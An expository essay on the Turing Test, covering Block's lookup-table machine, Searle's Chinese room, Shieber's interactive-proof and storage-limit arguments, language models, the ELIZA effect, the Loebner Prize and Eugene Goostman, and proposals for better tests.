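For the halting problem, let *x* stand for a program and its input, and let *f*(*x*, *s*) be 1 if the program halts within *s* steps and 0 otherwise. The answer changes at most once, from 0 to 1. Some questions need more changes. Putnam proved that the questions a procedure can answer with a fixed maximum number of changes are those built from questions like the halting problem using "and", "or" and "not". Without a fixed maximum, a procedure can answer more questions, including every question that a machine could settle if it could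 look up the answers to the halting problem. This follows from the Limit Lemma, which *On the arithmetical complexity of models* (2025) credits to the logician Joseph Shoenfield.

The limited halting problem separates computing an answer from converging on one. It does not show that a computer cannot learn, and Edmonds and Gershenson accept that a physical computer can both compute and learn. They expect that "formalists may well be dissatisfied" because the Turing machine has to halt and the learner does not. They reply that this difference is the crux, since a computation is defined by its result, whereas learning is an ongoing process.

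Under those definitions, learning differs from computation, but mainly because of how they use the words. Turing's own usage in 1936 was broader. In the selections reprinted in Epstein and Carnielli's *Turing and Post on Computability* (1989), he calls a number computable if a machine can write down its decimal. A machine that writes out one third as 0.333… never finishes, yet Turing counted the number as computable. Each digit is final once written, whereas the learner may have to change an entry.

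Edmonds and Gershenson have a better case when they stress interaction. *On the Compatibility Between Physics and Intelligent Organisms* points out that a Turing machine receives its input once, runs and returns a result, whereas a word processor keeps receiving input as it runs. So interactive programs are not, strictly speaking, Turing machines. A witness in a Turing Test is also interactive, but a program can answer each message by taking the whole conversation so far as a single input, computing a reply and stopping, much as language models do. The interrogator also expects an answer within a minute or so, and cannot wait for a witness to converge on one at some unknown time.

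### Designed and trained machines

Edmonds and Gershenson's boldest conclusion is that a purely designed Turing machine will never pass the test. The halting result would support this only if passing were like producing the correct table for every *n*, and there is no reason to think it is. People pass without being able to fill in such tables, and a witness only needs to give believable replies in a conversation of limited length.

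The halting result does rebut one argument for optimism, which is that engineers must be able to design a program that passes the test because people can pass it and the brain's processes are computable. Even if the brain is computable, this shows only that a suitable program exists. Similarly, one of the sixteen tables for *n* = 2 had to be correct, but knowing that did not tell anyone which one. Edmonds had made this point in 1999, when he argued that there are Turing machines that people cannot construct in a planned way.

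In a passage that Crisp quotes, Edmonds added that a method with random input might succeed where a deterministic one failed. But random input would not make *T* possible. Suppose a program that tosses coins printed the correct table more than half the time for every *n*. An ordinary program could work through the possible sequences of tosses until one table accounted for more than half of the probability, and then print that table. The ordinary program would then be a program like *T*, which cannot exist. Random choices can still make a search quicker. Turing recommended them for learning machines because many different forms of behaviour would probably satisfy the teacher, so a machine need not search through them in order.

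The practical case against writing everything by hand is much stronger. To fill the 10⁹ binary digits of storage in his forecast, Turing reckoned that sixty people might need fifty years, at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day:

60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹.

Turing's estimate assumed that the work was steady and that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He thought a quicker method desirable and proposed teaching a child machine.

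Language models also came from a quicker method. Their developers write the training procedure, and running it sets the weights. This supports Edmonds and Gershenson's view that design alone would not be enough.

They claim that a Turing machine cannot implement learning because the change is not "predefined", but training counts against this. A training run is a program that takes text as input, makes a limited number of adjustments and stops with a set of weights. The rule for changing the weights can stay the same throughout, even though the changes depend on the text. Turing addressed this puzzle in 1950 by explaining that a learning machine has fixed rules of operation, and that the rules it changes are less ambitious ones with "only an ephemeral validity". He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays in place while ordinary laws change.

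It is too strong to say that a hand-written program could "never" pass, although such programs have done badly and may continue to do so. In principle, somebody could type in every weight of a trained model without running the training. That program would behave exactly like the original, so an interrogator could not tell which one had learned from text. Nobody knows how to find those weights without training, so learning remains the practical way to build a machine that passes.

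## Whether a machine could pass without being intelligent

The philosopher of mind Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two machines could give the same replies but work so differently that one was fully intelligent and the other was not intelligent at all. He calls this view psychologism. It opposes behaviourism, the view that intelligence consists in what a system does or would do. By "intelligence" Block means the possession of thought or reason, so people who are bad at chess still have it.

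### The capacity to reply sensibly

Block began by making the behaviourist's definition of intelligence as strong as he could. If being intelligent just means passing the test, a machine that fails only because its keyboard is broken is by definition not intelligent. Relying on interrogators' verdicts is also a problem, because they may recognise an intelligent machine as a machine by its style, or be fooled by a program like ELIZA. Block therefore left the interrogator out of the definition and granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence.

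He also distinguished a disposition from a capacity. A person who is paralysed, or who has decided to play the fool, is not disposed to reply sensibly but still has the capacity to do so. He therefore defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to give "a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks, including those no interrogator happens to make, so passing by luck is not enough.

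The definition avoids the usual counterexamples to behaviourism. An actor can behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any, so the behaviour is not enough for pain. It is much harder to see how anyone could reply sensibly to everything without being intelligent. Block's counterexample is an unintelligent machine that does this by looking up its replies.

### The table machine

The argument has five steps:

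1. People type at a limited speed and English has a limited number of words, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour.
2. In some of these conversations, everything the machine says is sensible. A large and clever team could in principle list them all.
3. A simple machine could store the list and look up each reply. It would then have the capacity to reply sensibly to anything an interrogator might type in an hour, and it would pass.
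4. This machine would have no intelligence.
5. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its replies.

Suppose the interrogator types, "Do you like rain?" The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with this question, picks one at random and types its second line, "Only from indoors." The interrogator asks, "What if you're caught in it?" The machine finds the conversations that begin with these three lines and types the fourth line of one of them. To keep the personality consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. A neater version stores a branching tree with one reply to each possible remark.

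Block writes that the table machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since one of its programmers thought of any clever pun it makes. He compares it with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that somebody else thought of. But the person at the other end of the radio has to hear the question before replying, while the programmers wrote the table machine's replies before the interrogator arrived. Only the table machine has its own capacity to reply, so only it meets the behaviourist's definition of intelligence.

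Block rejects the objection that any machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. If engineers build in general methods of learning and solving problems, he argues, the machine's intelligence is its own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to its parents. He adds that the table machine would be equally unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without programmers, because its processing is too simple. Block says that intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, but admits that he cannot say much about what this is.

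The fourth step is the most open to dispute. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that nobody needs to write the replies. A program that calculates squares can be replaced by a list of squares made by running it in advance. Similarly, if cognitive scientists ever had a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table. McDermott considers this table an optimised version of the program, with the same intelligence and a shorter lifespan. Anyone who credits the program with mental states should then credit the table with them too.

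McDermott is right that the simplicity of looking things up proves little, because the table could be extremely complicated. It would even have to store the timing of each keystroke, since Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. Still, it seems more natural to say that the thinking took place while the original program was running, just as a sheet of worked answers only records reasoning that somebody has already done. Block's fourth step is plausible, but it relies on this kind of intuition.

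*Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. But Block can make the replies as lifelike as he wants, so any difference in linguistic behaviour would have to lie in something other than the words on the screen.

Block knew that nobody could build the machine. He cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that the machine need only be conceivable, because a definition of intelligence is a claim about a concept and one conceivable counterexample refutes it. This is a good argument against defining intelligence as the capacity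 to reply sensibly, but it does not affect the more modest claim, which Copeland attributes to Turing, that machines in the actual world think if they do well in the game.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle had published a different objection a year earlier, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person follows the rules for handling each shape and passes back answers that a native speaker might have written, but understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

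The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person in the room is only one part of the system. Nobody expects a single part of a brain to understand Chinese, and the room as a whole might understand it even if the person does not. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do everything in their head, and would still not understand Chinese.

Searle's claim is much broader than Block's because it applies to every program, however complicated. If Searle is right, no conversation with a digital computer could show that it understands anything. Block objects only to processing that is too simple, and thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. Block's argument is therefore easier to test, since an outside observer may be able to find out whether a machine is looking up its replies.

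### Proof by questioning

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Shieber (2007) argues that a pass can rule out, with a tiny, calculable chance of error, a machine that looks up its replies in a table. He agrees that such a machine is logically possible and that a pass therefore cannot prove intelligence with complete certainty. He borrows the idea from interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. In these, a "verifier" puts randomly chosen questions to a "prover" until the chance that the prover is bluffing becomes negligible.

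Shieber's example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same in structure if moving the dots around can turn one into the other. A square and a triangle with a tail both have four dots and four lines, but no rearrangement turns one into the other. With thousands of dots, the verifier may be unable to check this directly. Suppose the prover claims that two large graphs differ in structure. They proceed as follows:

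1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its dots and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover says which graph it came from.
3. The verifier compares the answer with the coin toss.

A sufficiently powerful prover can answer correctly every time if the graphs differ in structure, but if they have the same structure, it can't tell which one was shuffled and can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly *k* times in a row is 1 in 2*ᵏ*, which is less than one in a million after twenty rounds. A prover that keeps answering correctly therefore leaves the verifier almost certain that the graphs differ, without a conventional proof.

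Shieber compares the interrogator in a Turing Test to the verifier in an interactive proof, and the witness to the prover. This is an analogy, not a formal proof. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) call it the closest precedent for their formal treatment of imitation games.

The interrogator wants to establish whether the machine has a general capacity to reply sensibly, which Shieber explains with a dartboard. If someone throws a hundred darts at random and 75 land in the red area, the red area probably covers much more than half the board. The board represents all possible sequences of remarks by an interrogator, and the red area represents those to which the machine would reply sensibly. Shieber counts a machine as having the general capacity if the red area covers more than half the board. He doesn't require it to cover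 the whole board, because people sometimes reply foolishly too.

Now suppose that interrogators pick *k* sequences at random and the machine replies sensibly to more than three quarters of them. If it lacked the general capacity, the probability of such a result would be less than

*e*^(−*k*/16).

This is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. For 300, Shieber gives 1 in 10¹⁰, but the formula gives about 1 in 140 million. A person who replies sensibly 99% of the time would almost never score below three quarters, so the test would rarely reject people by mistake.

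The calculation assumes that the sequences are random and independent. Real interrogators are more predictable, and many begin by asking how the witness is. A machine that stored answers to the most common questions could do much better against them than the formula predicts. Shieber notes that interrogators who learn from earlier tests could in theory make errors even rarer. The reasoning works best when interrogators ask about things nobody would have thought to prepare for.

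A published transcript is also much weaker evidence than taking part in the test, because only the interrogator knows that the questions were not arranged beforehand. In the graph example, anybody could make up a list of coin tosses and matching answers. Likewise, a developer can publish a conversation about topics the program handles well.

### How large the table would have to be

A machine that had passed a thousand tests might have stored only those thousand conversations, which would take little space. Random questioning rules this out, because a machine that passes it could also have handled most of the conversations that did not take place. A lookup table would have to contain replies for those conversations too.

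Shieber uses the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate that English text carries about one bit per character. The figure is low because many letters are easy to guess, such as the *u* after a *q*. On average, each further character doubles the number of likely texts, so *n* characters from the interrogator allow about 2*ⁿ* of them. Covering only half of these texts barely reduces the builder's task, because half of 2*ⁿ* is 2*ⁿ*⁻¹, the number for a text one character shorter.

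Shieber compares this number with how much information the universe could hold. Physicists believe that nobody can store information at scales below about 10⁻³⁵ metres, because the energy needed would create a black hole. One bit in every cube with sides of this length gives 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. Light has had about 15 billion years to travel since the Big Bang, which limits the part of the universe that could affect the machine to less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. The product is 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which Shieber generously rounds up to 10²⁰⁰.

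He also gives two lower estimates. One is based on the principle that the information in a region depends on its surface area rather than its volume, and the other on the number of possible quantum states of the universe.

| Characters from the interrogator | Possible texts | Storage limit, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | |
| 300 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 10⁹⁰ (quantum states) |
| 400 | 3 × 10¹²⁰ | 10¹²⁰ (surface area) |
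| 670 | 5 × 10²⁰¹ | 10²⁰⁰ (volume) |

A table that fits in the universe can therefore cover only about 670 characters of conversation, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at a normal speaking rate of 200 words a minute. This limit hardly depends on the estimate of how much the universe can store. If it could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise only to about 4,000 characters, or 800 words, still less than five minutes of speech.

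*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) later shortened the limit. Shieber calculates that the size of the universe alone limits a memorizing machine to about 37 seconds of conversation, but a machine that large could take billions of years to fetch a reply. The limit falls to 27 seconds when signals have to cross the machine at the speed of light, and to 18 seconds when storage is limited by surface area. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, could sustain less than six seconds of conversation.

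These times are for speech, and typing is slower. An interrogator who types 100 words during a five-minute test produces about 500 characters, which allows 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible texts. A table covering all of them would fit within Shieber's generous limit of 10²⁰⁰ but not within the better limit of 10¹²⁰, and nobody could build it in either case. How much the interrogator types matters more than how long the test lasts, and a table has the best chance of passing when the interrogator types only a few words.

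Block suggested that his machine might exist somewhere if matter were infinitely divisible, since the tapes could then fit into a space the size of a head. Shieber replies that the limit based on surface area holds however finely matter can be divided.

Block's better answer is that anyone who requires an intelligent machine to reply sensibly without an enormous table of stored replies has accepted psychologism, because they have set a condition on its inner workings. Shieber can agree, since he accepts that intelligence needs more than sensible replies. He argues that an interrogator can check for this extra condition by conversation alone. If so, Block is right about the concept of intelligence, but the table is no reason to doubt that a machine that passes the test is intelligent.

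### Small machines that might not think

Shieber does not claim that everything other than a table is intelligent, and he says another argument might still defeat the test. He describes a six-line program that needs almost no storage and passes two Turing Tests at once by sending each interrogator's messages to the other. Block has a similar story about a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Experimenters can prevent this trick by cutting the witness off from other people, but they have to know to do so.

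Block also imagined a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and types whatever that person would have typed. It would keep solving the same equations for as long as the conversation lasted, so its storage need not grow exponentially and Shieber's limit does not exclude it. Another of Block's machines uses a description of a person's psychology to work out what they would say. Block called these machines "arguably" unintelligent. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that his claim about exact simulation of a person went too far. It is hard to see why a machine that reproduced every step of a person's thinking should count as unintelligent, since its processing would be as rich as theirs.

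A more practical machine might combine a small table with tricks like ELIZA's. Block observes that the machine need not be perfect, because people get bored, misread questions and talk without listening. If the questions are unrestricted, though, it would have to work in most possible conversations, not just the usual ones. Shieber's calculation does not prove this impossible, but it becomes less obvious that the tricks are only tricks as they handle more kinds of conversation.

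### Are language models in the gap?

A language model is far too small to be Block's table. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or about 2⁴⁴. Even at one bit per entry, a table of that size would cover only about 44 characters from the interrogator, or roughly nine words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, also conclude that the models are not literally table machines. Models memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they produce text that was not in their training data. If a model makes a new pun, there may be no programmer like Jones who thought of it first.

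Some critics make the subtler claim that a model is a "stochastic look-up table", which matches a question to similar ones in its training data and chooses a likely continuation. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that this is not a complete explanation. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it lets the system deal with the feature reliably in varied circumstances, and the state plays a causal part in this. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and about the ink its printers had. Someone navigating with it uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents only the streets.

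Grammar provides a test of the kind of processing Yetman describes. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model must choose "are" rather than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Models generally get this right. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and its choice of verbs got worse. The model had evidently been using that information. This is good evidence of such processing, though only for a small part of grammar. Yetman leaves open whether such representations amount to thoughts or understanding.

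A critic can accept all this and still say that models succeed only on questions close to their training examples. Millière and Buckner take this worry seriously, because rewording a task can make a model's performance collapse. That would distinguish the model from a person who understands the task. But people also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a problem, and a mistake may come from something other than a lack of understanding.

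Millière and Buckner reject the argument that models cannot reason because they only predict the next word. They call it the "redescription fallacy", because it treats the aim of a model's first stage of training as a full description of what the finished model does. Predicting words is a reason to deny that a model thinks only if nothing could predict words by thinking. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly finds that two strategies for showing that language models have no minds are not decisive, and that both tend to assume what they set out to prove.

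Philosophers who reject the easy dismissals still disagree about whether language models think or are intelligent. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue from considerations about rationality that they do not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that this argument fails and that models may think by association alone, without reasoning. In people, the word "salt" may bring "pepper" to mind this way, without any inference. A purely associative thinker would count as intelligent under Block's definition of intelligence as the possession of "thought or reason", but many people would expect more. The philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues, go further and argue that language models already have human-level intelligence, as Leiter Reports noted in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026).

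Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks interrogators can ignore the dispute. Like Turing, he appeals to how people judge one another, and he considers the complaint that models are parrots irrelevant. He accepts that models may still not be intelligent. His account describes well how interrogators reach a verdict, but Block asked whether the verdict is true.

Language models therefore fall in the gap that Shieber left, since they are compact machines whose intelligence is in dispute. They are very different from Block's example because they do much more than look up stored replies. It is harder to say whether their processing is rich enough to count as intelligent, partly because Block never specified how rich it must be. More conversation may not settle the question, since a model that reasons and one that only associates could give the same answer to many questions. The experiment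 with singular and plural worked because researchers could change the model's internal states and observe the effects, which no interrogator in a Turing Test can do.

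## The human judge as part of the measurement

An interrogator can only read what the witnesses write, so the result of a Turing Test depends partly on who the interrogator is. On one view, the interrogator is a measuring instrument that can give a wrong reading. On another, people's responses to a machine are part of what makes it intelligent, much as the way things look to people is part of what makes them red.

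### Minds read into simple programs

The best-known fault of human judges is the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, yet after exchanging a few messages with it she asked him to leave the room, treating the conversation as private.

Weizenbaum explained in 1966 why the role of a therapist suited ELIZA. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. ELIZA can make the same request without any knowledge of boats, because the person typing assumes that there is a reason for it.

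Turing had felt something similar with even simpler equipment. *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) quotes his 1948 remark that anyone who plays chess against a paper machine feels that the opponent is "something alive".

The ELIZA effect need not produce wrong verdicts in a Turing Test. ELIZA's early users were not trying to expose a machine, and people who are trying will ask different questions. Proudfoot (2022) argues in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* that the three-party test also offers some protection. An interrogator who tends to see minds everywhere will see one in each witness but must still choose between them, so over many games the tendency should favour neither. This holds only if both witnesses encourage the tendency equally, and a program that asks sympathetic questions may benefit from it more than a person who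 gives one-word answers.

### The Loebner Prize

The businessman Hugh Loebner sponsored the Loebner Prize, the longest series of public contests based on the Turing Test. The contests began in 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston and continued for almost three decades. Judges conversed by text with programs and human volunteers. The program they found most human-like won a bronze medal, even if it fooled nobody, but no program ever won the gold medal.

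The early contests limited each witness to a single topic. The 1991 winner, Joseph Weintraub's *PC Therapist*, offered "whimsical conversation", in which an irrelevant reply can seem like a joke. Five of the ten judges took it for a person. Later contests dropped the limit on topics, and the time allowed varied from five minutes in 2008 to twenty-five in 2010. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) describes a winning program that sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed.

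Shieber (1993) argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the contest had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful outcome, and that it was inappropriate given the technology of the time. When no entrant can hold a real conversation, the prize goes to the entrant that best hides that inability.

The judges also mistook humans for machines. In 1991, three of them took Cynthia Clay, a volunteer answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. One explained that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Hayes and Ford mention a woman, perhaps Clay, whom some judges rated as a machine because her paragraphs were long, well written and informative. These judges were right that the replies were unusually knowledgeable or polished, but wrong to take this as a sign of a machine.

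Embarrassment probably made judges more likely to mistake people for machines, as Turing had feared. Proudfoot describes the judges in the early contests as extremely suspicious and says they would rather call a person a machine than be fooled by a machine. Wheeler (2020) points out in *Deceptive Appearances* that this bias most affects tests with a single witness at a time.

### Eugene Goostman

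In 2014, the University of Reading organised a Turing test at the Royal Society in London, separate from the Loebner Prize. Thirty judges each questioned a hidden program and a hidden person side by side for five minutes, and ten of them (33%) picked the program Eugene Goostman as the human.

Goostman's developers presented the program as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, a character that excused its faults. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, notes that judges were less likely to blame a computer for odd answers that seemed to come from a boy writing in a foreign language. Vladimir Veselov, one of the developers, said that a boy that age could claim to know anything without being expected to know everything. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked a public version of the program how many legs a camel has, it answered between two and four, perhaps three, and then asked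 about his job.

Such a character weakens the result as evidence of intelligence because it makes passing easier for unintelligent programs. The organisers could have reduced this advantage by using real 13-year-olds from Ukraine as the human witnesses. Judges would then have compared the program's broken English with theirs, and an evasive answer about camels would have stood out more.

Researchers mostly ignored the announcement of the first reported pass. Pantsar observes that they had written so much about the Turing Test that one might have expected them to treat a pass as a monumental event. They evidently did not trust the judges' verdict. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus say that the test measures gullibility.

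### Failing to find a difference

Hayes and Ford argue that the problem lies in the test's design, so better judges would not remove it. Psychology students learn early not to design experiments that succeed by detecting nothing. The experimenter cannot specify how hard to look, and someone can always ask whether a harder or different search would have found something. A machine passes the Turing Test when interrogators fail to find a difference, which may be because the machine is intelligent or because nobody asked a question that would have revealed one.

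Hayes and Ford conclude that Turing's game between a man and a woman has no stable endpoint, because how hard it is depends on what the interrogator knows. For example, the linguist Robin Lakoff found that American women tended to use more colour words than men, distinguishing crimson from scarlet where a man would say "red". An interrogator who knows this can look out for it, so a man who wants to win has to know it too. Researchers may then discover another difference that he would also have to learn.

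Interrogators also learn from earlier machines. Some people found ELIZA quite human-like when it first appeared, but by the time of the Loebner contests, judges recognised many programs as machines as soon as they noticed a slight resemblance to it. A program could therefore pass one year and fail a few years later without any change to its code.

Two of their other criticisms are weaker. They say the test can detect only complete success, since a man who seemed unfeminine in 10% of what he said would almost always lose. But the win rate measures partial success, since a machine that wins 40% of its games has done better than one that wins 10%. They also say that half of all people would fail, because the judge must always name one of the two players as the machine. But if two people played each other, each would win about half the time, which is enough to pass by the usual standard.

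The main objection remains, and a little algebra shows how much harm careless interrogators can do. Let *c* be the share of games in which the interrogator makes no effort and guesses, and let *a* be the share of the other games in which an attentive interrogator correctly identifies the machine. The machine's win rate is then

*w* = *c*/2 + (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*).

Suppose interrogators guess at random in 60% of games and pay attention in the rest, where they are right 90% of the time. The machine then wins 34% of games (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1), slightly more than Goostman did, even though attentive interrogators usually recognise it.

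### What a weak program can repair

A deliberately weak control such as ELIZA lets experimenters measure this carelessness. If attentive interrogators always recognise the weak program, it wins only half the games in which the interrogator guesses, so its win rate is *c*/2. A win rate of 30% for the control would mean that interrogators were guessing in 60% of games. The machine that won 34% of its games would then have fooled attentive interrogators only 10% of the time.

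Suppose another machine wins 50% of its games against the same interrogators. Guesses account for 30 percentage points, and the other 20 come from the 40% of games in which interrogators were paying attention. Attentive interrogators were also wrong half the time, so carelessness cannot explain the result. The control would be useless only if it also won about half its games, because then nearly everyone was probably guessing.

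Playing more games helps with another part of the objection. Nobody can prove that there is no difference, but 500 wins in 1,000 games would show that any difference is probably small for interrogators of that kind.

Neither method shows what better interrogators would have found. A control like ELIZA can expose interrogators who are inattentive or unable to spot a simple machine, but identifying ELIZA does not prove that they could spot a more convincing one. They may also recognise ELIZA because they have met it before, which is little evidence of how well they would examine an unfamiliar witness. Experimenters can add several controls of increasing quality, recruit skilled interrogators and give them more time. Recent studies of language models also record interrogators' strategies and accuracy.

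A control cannot correct judges' mistaken ideas about people either. One judge thought nobody could know so much about Shakespeare and so took Clay, a human, for a machine. That judge was paying attention and would probably have recognized ELIZA as a program, but paying more attention would not have corrected the mistake about Clay.

### Intelligence as an "emotional concept"

All these repairs assume that whether a machine is intelligent does not depend on what the interrogator thinks. Some of Turing's remarks suggest a different view. In his 1948 report, he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own "state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, quotes the passage at length and points out that the chess experiment directly follows it.

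Turing argued that people are unlikely to see intelligence in something if they can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan. One person might therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, did not. He made the same point on the radio in 1952, saying that once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking.

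Proudfoot reads these remarks as an early response-dependence theory. A concept is response-dependent if whether it applies to something depends partly on how people respond to that thing. Colour is the standard example. Proudfoot gives this formula for it:

*x* is red if and only if, in normal conditions, *x* looks red to normal subjects.

A tomato reflects light of certain wavelengths, but on this theory that is not enough to make it red. It also has to look red to people with normal sight in ordinary light. Proudfoot's corresponding formula for a computer *x* amounts to this:

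*x* is intelligent if *x* seems intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game played in the actual world with no limit on topics.

The second formula uses "if" rather than "if and only if" because Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail the test. "In the actual world" excludes machines like Block's table, which nobody could build. "Seems intelligent" means the machine fools interrogators at least as often as the man does in the game between a man and a woman.

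This reading explains why Turing asked whether a machine would fool somebody, when he could have tested its behaviour alone with a series of tasks. It also explains why he thought he could replace "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. If being intelligent depends partly on seeming intelligent to people, a game that tests how a machine seems to people is a natural substitute.

According to Proudfoot, two other scholars, Peter Millican and Gonçalves, read Turing's word "emotional" as a warning about prejudice against machines. Proudfoot (2014) had already pointed out in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* that Turing used the word in several ways, and she later used this distinction to answer both scholars. Turing called some objections to thinking machines "purely emotional", meaning that no argument could answer them, and he described signals of reward and punishment to a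 learning machine as emotional communication. Neither use implies that every judgement of intelligence is irrational.

That reply shows the response-dependence reading is possible, but the passage does not require it. Turing described when people regard something as intelligent, not when it is intelligent. Wheeler, who accepts a version of the reading, acknowledges that it involves taking "regard" to mean "rightly regard".

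### Normal interrogators and changing fashions

In a response-dependence theory, only the responses of normal observers in normal conditions determine whether something has a property. A red tomato looks brownish under some street lamps and may look much like a green one to a colour-blind person, but it is still red. Proudfoot finds similar conditions in Turing's descriptions of the game. The interrogator must be average and not an expert on machines, the conversation must be unrestricted, and the witnesses must be out of sight. Weizenbaum's secretary was not questioning hidden witnesses to find out which was human, so on this account she was not a normal interrogator, and the theory can treat the ELIZA effect as a mistake.

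Proudfoot's formula has more trouble with changes in what is normal. People's expectations of machines can change within a decade, whereas human eyesight has hardly changed in thousands of years. Suppose average interrogators in 1966 would have picked a certain program as the human half the time, but those thirty years later would have spotted it at once. By the formula, the program was intelligent in 1966, but it is unclear what to say about it in 1996. Either the program lost its intelligence without itself changing, or only one generation of interrogators counts.

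Shlomo Danziger accepts something close to this consequence. On his interpretation, as Proudfoot describes it, a machine is intelligent if society perceives it as a potentially intelligent entity. Proudfoot rejects this as a reading of Turing. He thought it absurd to settle the question by a Gallup poll, and said that people who saw what a machine could do would still answer, "I wouldn't call it thinking". She argues that verdicts in the game can be objective, in the sense of free from personal bias, because its rules filter out individual quirks. This distinguishes the game from an opinion poll, but it does not solve the problem of fashion, because the rules do not filter out a prejudice that everyone shares, including the average interrogator.

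Wheeler also objects that, on Proudfoot's theory, an AI expert who denies that a machine is intelligent is wrong simply for disagreeing with a novice, which seems the wrong reason. Wheeler adds that the theory may be circular, because it explains intelligence by an interrogator's judgements, and making a judgement already takes intelligence. Its explanation of redness avoids this problem because it relies on sensations of red, which are not themselves red.

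Wheeler's solution is to compare intelligence with water instead of colour. People first picked out water by its look, feel and taste, and later discovered that it was H₂O. Anything with a different composition is not water, however much it looks and tastes like it. In the same way, an interrogator would provisionally judge a machine intelligent, on the assumption that it shares some underlying pattern of computation with other intelligent things. If researchers found that the machine lacked this pattern, they could withdraw the verdict.

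This removes the problem of fashion, since the pattern stays the same when expectations change. But it also makes the interrogator an instrument that can be wrong again. Chemists know what water is made of, but nobody has identified a pattern of computation that all intelligent things share, so we can't yet check an interrogator's provisional verdict against anything.

### A community in place of an interrogator

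Pantsar agrees that people should judge a machine's intelligence from its behaviour, but changes who the judges are and how long they have. Pantsar mainly objects that the Turing Test rewards deception. Deception is not necessarily a sign of intelligence. Some birds pretend to be injured to lead predators away, and biologists usually regard this as instinct. A machine could also be intelligent without being able to impersonate anyone.

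The proposed "community-based intelligence test" has three stages:

1. An AI system joins an online community, such as a group of mathematicians, in the way a new human member would.
2. It takes part in the community's work and conversation for a long time, perhaps a couple of years. The other members do not know that a machine has joined.
3. The experimenters find out whether the members recognised it as a machine.

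If several people joined when the system did, the experimenters can reveal that one newcomer was a machine and ask the members which one. If it joined alone, they can ask the members to rate one another's intelligence, and the system passes if its ratings are no lower than the human members'. Asking whether the newcomer is a computer would make members suspicious, as it did the Loebner judges.

Developers should not design the system to pass the test. A mathematical system would instead try to prove interesting theorems and explain them, as its colleagues do. Passing would be evidence of mathematical intelligence only. Some deception remains, because the system needs a name, an email address and perhaps a university affiliation. It would admit to being a computer if asked, but Pantsar counts the question itself as a sign that the system has failed.

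The test has clear advantages over five minutes of small talk, because members of a community are experts in its subject and have their own reasons to notice incompetence. Mathematicians would soon reject a program that changed the subject whenever somebody found an error in its proof, even if it claimed to be a child.

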